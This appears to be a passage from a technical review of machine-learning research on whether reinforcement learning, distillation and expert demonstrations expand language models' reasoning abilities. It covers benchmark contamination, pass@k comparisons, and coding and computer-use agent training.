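Even when guessing is ruled out, a comparison can mislead if it underestimates the base model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, than with the problem alone. Neither model had learned to use the template in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the models back to the level they could already reach without the template. A researcher who tested the base model only with the template would mistake this recovery for new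 ability.

Token limits can distort the comparison between a distilled model and its base. A low limit hides some of the benefit of demonstrations, but a high one lets the distilled model use more tokens than its base can. Qwen2.5-Math models can handle only 4,096 tokens, while models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often need more. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* that distilled models lost substantial accuracy at the 4,096-token limit set in the code released by Yue and colleagues. They raised the limit to 16,000 for models that could use it.

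The choice of exam matters too. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), three models trained with reinforcement learning all beat their base model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 when given few attempts per problem. With 32 attempts on AIME 2026, however, the base model scored 36.7%, matching one trained model and beating the other two, which scored 30.0% and 26.7%. Those gaps are two and three problems.

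Contamination is a more serious problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in most comparisons of mixed-policy methods. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
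| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, so it must have seen many of them before. Training with random rewards raised its score on that benchmark but hardly improved Llama's.

If test problems leaked into the base model's training data, they can hide evidence that later training taught it to solve new problems. A base model that remembers an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which leaves less room for improvement and makes real learning look like sharpening of abilities the model already had. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. On these problems, only training with correct rewards produced steady gains, and it took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past its estimated ceiling. Leakage is less of a concern for scores on AIME 2025 than for those on MATH-500 or AMC.

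### Counting different solutions

A problem counts as solved under pass@k whether the model can solve it in one way or many. Matsutani and colleagues tried to count the distinct paths a model takes. They sampled 256 solutions per problem from public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and compared every pair of solutions using chrF, which scores their overlap in character sequences from 0 to 100. They then clustered the correct and incorrect solutions separately, grouping those with an average similarity of at least 60, and counted each group as one path.

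On AIME and AMC problems, reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of incorrect paths, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. It usually reduced the number of correct paths too. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions increased the number of correct paths but left many incorrect ones. Matsutani and colleagues think these effects explain why SFT followed by reinforcement learning works.

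Higher accuracy alone explains part of this pattern. If a model's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the number of correct solutions among 256 attempts rises from about 26 to 128. More correct solutions will usually form more groups, even if the model has learned no new method. The loss of correct paths under reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because it happened even though the number of correct solutions generally rose. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which gained correct paths under reinforcement learning.

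The measure also depends on wording, so two solutions that use the same method but share few phrases count as two paths. The distilled models write much longer texts than their base models, and the public models also learned from different data. To check whether having several solutions per problem caused the extra paths, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a small set with one solution per problem. The number of correct paths still rose after five passes. So a small SFT set doesn't always narrow the range of a model's solutions, at least when the model has not yet learned to reason at length.

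A second analysis split the solutions into sentences and grouped similar sentences into 2,000 types. When the types were ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the type at rank $R$ fell roughly as $e^{-\lambda R}$. Reinforcement learning multiplied the base model's $\lambda$ by about 2.5, and SFT cut it to about a third. For example, if frequency halved every 50 ranks in the base model, it would halve about every 20 ranks after reinforcement learning and about every 150 after SFT.

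Reinforcement learning mostly kept the base model's sentence types, while SFT changed them considerably. This is consistent with demonstrations adding material from outside the base model, but a change of style alone would produce the same result.

### New knowledge or a new style

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to teach a model only the style of a stronger model's solutions, to find out which part of those solutions helps it solve problems it couldn't solve before. They sampled 256 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at each of 7,500 MATH training problems and discarded every problem it never solved. They then trained it to imitate up to four correct solutions to each remaining problem, written by the stronger model, QwQ-32B.

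Its single-attempt score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large $k$ its advantage over the base model disappeared on both MATH-500 and AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which started from the same base model but imitated about 800,000 examples, still outperformed the base model at large $k$. It scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 with 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512.

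Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a model solve new problems only when it adds knowledge, but their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowledge. The style-only model imitated at most 30,000 solutions, and QwQ-32B could have used facts unknown to the student even on problems the student sometimes solved. The lead on AIME 2025 is also only four problems. A safer conclusion is that imitating a modest number of expert solutions to problems a model can already solve sharpens the model. ReLIFT's results are consistent with this, since imitation helped only on problems the model had failed.

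Style-only imitation may even eliminate some of the base model's rare successes. Of 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the style-only model never solved 7, while the DeepSeek model never solved 2. Some of these losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256.

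### When the demonstration comes from the base model

PrefixRL's solutions came from the model it trained, so that model could already produce each of them, given enough samples. Whether such training takes a model beyond its base depends on how many samples the base is allowed, and researchers set very different limits. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as within reach if the success rate exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a capability gain when the starting model fails a problem in all 16 attempts and the trained model solves it in one. A model with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of failing 16 times, so some of these gains would count as sharpening under Kim and colleagues' stricter definition. Even with its looser definition, the paper attributes most of the progress under RLVR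 to problems the starting model could already solve within 16 attempts.

Training on a solution can be useful even if the base model could already produce it. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts, finding a solution takes 5,000 attempts on average. If training on that solution raises the success rate to 20%, each later use takes about five. But if the base model would write the decisive step only once in a trillion attempts, no realistic amount of sampling would find it, while an outside demonstration can supply it. A pass@256 of zero doesn't distinguish this problem, which needs an expert, from the first, which sampling can solve.

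Reinforcement learning can also make a model's solutions more useful to imitate without widening the range of problems it can solve. When Kim and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B imitate its own correct solutions, its MATH-500 score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When it instead imitated correct solutions by its RLVR-trained version, it reached 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. Yet the RLVR-trained version's pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was 97.0%, almost the same as the base model's 97.2%.

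### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

If a model gains new abilities by imitating a teacher, the teacher's abilities might also limit how far the model can improve. Wang and colleagues, who built the Nemotron-Cascade models, provide a direct test. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters, and then ran several stages of reinforcement learning. The scores are for one attempt.

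| Benchmark | Student after SFT | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

After imitation, the student scored below its teacher on all five tests. After reinforcement learning, it scored above the teacher in coding but not in mathematics or science. So the teacher's level need not limit a student that can go on learning from rewards. But a higher single-attempt score doesn't show that the student solves problems the teacher would fail to solve in hundreds of attempts.

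A student can also surpass a weak teacher through imitation alone. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), larger models trained to imitate the reasoning of smaller ones outperformed these teachers, and in some cases also outperformed copies of themselves trained directly with reinforcement learning. The students had more capacity than their teachers, so they probably learned from the demonstrations how to use knowledge they already had.

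Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, make a student exaggerate what its teacher has learned. The student writes its own solutions and receives the teacher's probabilities for each token, and training aims for

$$\log\pi_\theta = \log\pi^* + (\lambda-1)\left(\log\pi^* - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which it started. With $\lambda=1$ the student copies the teacher. With $\lambda>1$ it moves further in the direction in which the teacher moved. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher's training raised the probability of one of them from 20% to 50%. With $\lambda=1.25$, the student aims for about 59%.

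In one experiment, the teachers were copies of the student, each trained with reinforcement learning in a different subject. A single student that learned from them outperformed all of them on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The result shows that a student can extend its teachers' progress, but these teachers brought no outside expertise because they came from the student's own base model.

In 2026, frontier models proved theorems that no human had proved, but their developers have not published enough about the training to show what demonstrations contributed.

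## Evidence from coding and agent tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics. In coding, unit tests make lucky guesses rare and allow partial credit for passing some of them. Agent tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large code repository, may take dozens of actions before the model receives any reward.

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with RLVR-trained ones in coding as well as in mathematics, so demonstrations could be useful here too. But there is little controlled evidence on how to use them. One study of agents that operate graphical interfaces compares SFT-then-RL with mixed-policy training on the same tasks, but it does not test prefix guidance. There is no known comparison of all three methods on LiveCodeBench or on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects.

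### Partial credit in place of demonstrations

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (September 2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning without demonstrations can teach a model to solve coding problems it initially never solves. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles that require picking out tapes with a given pattern, with 128 attempts at each.

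GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues then switched that model to the all-or-nothing reward. It succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts for about 450 more steps, and then improved abruptly until it could solve the whole family of puzzles.

This is strong evidence of expansion. If each of the 100 test puzzles got 128 attempts, all 12,800 attempts failed, which puts the average success rate below about 0.02%. But partial credit did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a fully correct program.

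Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit only if they were closely related. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model well, while similarly difficult ones about reading the tape as a number did not. This agrees with POPE's finding that an unrelated easy problem did little to help a model solve a hard one.

Reinforcement learning may fail to improve a model even on problems it occasionally solves. *DRIVE* (2025) reports GRPO training on four LiveCodeBench problems with eight rollouts each. Accuracy on one problem rose from 12% to 36.7%, but on another it stayed at 12.5%. At that rate, about two-thirds of eight-rollout groups contain a success, so a lack of rewards can't fully explain why accuracy didn't improve. *DRIVE* uses many more rollouts on hard problems, while *RefineRL* (2026) gives partial credit, with larger increases for passing later tests.

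### Examples that disappear from the prompt

POPE's hints reveal part of the solution to the problem at hand. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, instead show the model complete solutions to other problems. At step $t$ of $T$, each prompt includes two worked examples with probability

$$p_t = p_{\text{start}} + \frac{t-1}{T-1}\,(p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})$$

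In the main experiments this falls from 0.5 to 0. The model trains only on its own responses, and it takes the final test without examples.

The first tests used five tasks from Reasoning Gym, which generates puzzles automatically. Each task had 20 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. The table gives the March 2026 success rates on new problems.

| Task | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B, with examples | Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B, with examples |
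|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a rule for number sequences (ARC-1D) | 26.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Manipulating a matrix | 6.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Spelling backwards | 51.0 | 52.7 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Sorting words | 53.3 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 48.0 | 60.7 | 20.7 | 22.0 |

Examples helped in all ten comparisons, though sometimes by only a point or two. The results were less consistent with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. Qwen's score on word sorting rose from 20.3% to 67.3%, but its score on matrices fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. Too many examples can also lower scores. When every prompt included them at the start, Qwen scored 23% on ARC-1D, compared with 26% without any.

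The harder test was Q, a terse language for financial databases that evaluates expressions from right to left. Agashe and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had pretrained on Q text. They trained it on 542 problems, with a bank of 50 example programs, and tested it on 136 other problems.

| Training, March 2026 | Valid Q programs | Unit tests passed | Problems solved |
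|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| None, with examples in the test prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with disappearing examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

With GRPO alone, the model learned to write valid Q programs but rarely solved problems with them, even though the reward included partial credit. With examples, it wrote slightly fewer valid programs but solved five times as many problems.

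The examples probably helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining, rather than supplying knowledge it lacked. It had already been trained on a lot of Q, and 50 short programs are unlikely to contain everything the test problems require. Running the same experiment on a model without the extra pretraining would test this explanation. Agashe and colleagues don't compare their method with SFT, although their 50 programs came from an existing SFT dataset.

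### Rewarding similarity to the expert's next step

Another way to learn from a failed task is to reward its steps separately. In Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in October 2025, the model sees a problem and the expert's steps so far. It reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. Its reward is

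$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and $M$ is the total length of the passages that match. A response in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then compares eight attempts at the same step. Since they usually differ in how closely they match the expert, the model can learn even if it would never finish the whole task.

The reward measures how similar the wording is, which doesn't always reflect how similar the behaviour is. Suppose the expert's next command is `cat src/parser.py`, which displays a file. In a character-by-character comparison, `less src/parser.py`, which displays the same file, scores 0.80, and `cat src/lexer.py`, which displays a different file, scores 0.79.

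Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for software engineering on 134,000 steps from 5,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful trajectories (complete records of an agent's actions).

| SWE-bench Verified, October 2025 | Told which files to edit | Had to find the files |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B, trained with SFT | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| SRL | 14.8% | 8.6% |

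SWE-Gym-7B started from the same model but used different training trajectories, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the step rewards from that of the data.

Deng and colleagues added RLVR after SRL only in mathematics, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard problems. This raised the average score from 27.6 to 28.3, compared with 24.5 for RLVR alone and 17.4 for SFT followed by RLVR. However, the seven individual scores listed for SRL average 26.9, not the reported 27.6. That is almost the same as the 26.6 for R³, which starts the model from partial expert solutions and rewards only the final answer. The mathematics results therefore give little reason to prefer SRL's similarity reward to R³'s use of partial solutions.

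### The same trajectories for imitation and reinforcement learning

*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, compares SFT with a form of reinforcement learning on the same expert trajectories, a comparison that is missing for SRL. In the reinforcement learning, the model starts from a position within a trajectory and takes one action, and a checker rewards any action that would serve the same purpose as the expert's.

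At 71% of randomly chosen positions in the expert demonstrations, the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. PivotRL therefore keeps only difficult positions with mixed results. On τ²-Bench, which tests conversations that require tools, rewarding only exact copies of the expert's action gave 57.3%, slightly below SFT's 58.4%. Accepting equivalent actions raised the score to 59.7%, and also selecting positions raised it to 63.8%.

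The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking separately for four kinds of task. The last two columns show how each training run affected the model's LiveCodeBench score, which was 66.5% before training. All scores date from March 2026.

| Test of the trained skill | Before | SFT | PivotRL | LiveCodeBench after SFT | LiveCodeBench after PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
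| SWE-bench Verified | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 | 57.3 | 67.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 45.2 | 64.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

The model fixed software issues better after SFT than after PivotRL, but SFT on that task lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 9 points. After SFT on terminal tasks, its AIME 2025 score fell from 86.0% to 21.6%, while PivotRL kept it at 82.9%. That 64.4-point drop after SFT is much larger than the 4 to 8 points that Bansal and colleagues measured outside mathematics, and testing only the trained skill would not reveal it.

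*PivotRL* does not test SFT followed by reinforcement learning on this model. NVIDIA used both stages for Nemotron 3 Super, whose SWE-bench Verified score rose from 12.9% after SFT to 61.3% after a reinforcement learning stage that included PivotRL. That stage also trained the model on other tasks, so the gain can't be credited to one method. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes another stage in which the model attempts whole software tasks and gets a reward only if its code passes the tests.

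SWE-bench Verified has become less informative. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparisons between copies of the same model are still useful, but small differences are weak evidence.

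### Hints after a failed attempt

Hints have had one substantial test on software tasks. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 817 tasks. When the model failed a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the correct code change and the error message to suggest a plan, a correction and the files to edit. With these hints, the model solved an average of 165 tasks per round, up from 138.

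The researchers trained with DPO on pairs of successful and failed attempts that they had collected beforehand, so the method is further from standard RLVR than POPE is. Some of the attempts came from Claude.

| Training of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | SWE-bench Verified, 1 attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | not reported |
| SFT on successful attempts | 20.8% | not reported |
| DPO without hinted attempts | 19.8% | 34.2% |
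| DPO with hinted attempts | 22.4% | 38.4% |

The gain from hints was larger at 32 attempts than at one, as with POPE on hard mathematics problems. But the 2.6-point gain is only 13 tasks, and Da and colleagues give an uncertainty of 3.6 points for the 22.4% score. SFT on attempts that included hints scored 16.8%, 4 points lower than SFT on attempts without hints. Da and colleagues suspect that the model came to depend too much on the hints.

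The effect on competitive programming looks smaller. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports that hints raised a LiveCodeBench score from 15.5% to 16.5% when the reward came from static checks of the code. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), the model rewrites its own prompts without expert input, and the main benefit on LiveCodeBench is faster learning early in training.

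### Turning expert trajectories into the model's own

An expert agent may use actions that the model being trained doesn't have. In January 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that reads screenshots and operates a computer with clicks and keystrokes. Their expert, Agent S2, divides the work among several components and has some commands that UI-TARS lacks.

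Their method, BEPA (Bi-Level Expert-to-Policy Assimilation), has the model redo the expert's work in its own way:

1. GPT-4o summarises each of 115 successful expert trajectories as a short plan.
2. The model attempts each task with the plan in its prompt. Its 88 successful attempts go into a store.
3. During GRPO, if all eight rollouts on a task fail, the stored attempt replaces one of them, without the plan.
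4. When the model succeeds by itself, its new attempt replaces the stored one.

Of the training methods compared with BEPA, plain GRPO used no expert trajectories. The others used trajectories from Agent S2, converted into the model's format where necessary. The benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 computer tasks, 128 of which were used for training.

| Training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, January 2026 | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
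|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 5.7 | 22.9 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 1.7 | 17.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 5.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with an added SFT loss | 53.6 | 3.5 | 20.9 |
| LUFFY | 65.4 | 2.2 | 24.1 |
| BEPA | 73.2 | 10.3 | 32.1 |

The two-stage recipe did best in mathematics but worst on these computer-use tasks. LUFFY did better than GRPO on the training tasks but worse on the held-out ones. The model trained with LUFFY apparently learned particular tasks without getting better at using a computer in general.

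BEPA's advantage came partly from its choice of trajectories. A simpler method, which inserted a converted expert trajectory whenever every rollout failed, scored 23.9% overall. Using the model's own planned attempts instead raised the score to 27.3%, and updating the stored trajectories during training accounted for the rest of BEPA's gain. The expert's actions were very different from what the model would usually produce. On 19 tasks examined in detail, 58% of the tokens in the original expert trajectories had a probability below 20% under the model, compared with 32% after conversion and 11% in the model's own planned attempts.

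The held-out scores are low because the expert and the starting model together had solved at most 30 of those 241 tasks. BEPA solved about 11 more of the 241 than the starting model did. It also raised success from 18.5% to 35.2% on 54 tasks that the starting model had failed five times but could solve with a plan. The starting rate of 18.5% means that the model could already solve many of these tasks some of the time, so the improvement is weak evidence that training expanded what it could do. The best system in the paper's comparison scored 42.4% on the full benchmark, but all the systems compared predate the current generation of models.

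SFT-then-RL's poor result in this experiment is also hard to interpret. The SFT stage used only about a hundred expert trajectories in a different format, whereas the same method succeeded in mathematics with 46,000 solutions. Wang and colleagues did not try SFT on the 88 attempts that the model had produced from the expert's plans. That test would have shown whether the problem was imitation itself or the choice of what to imitate.
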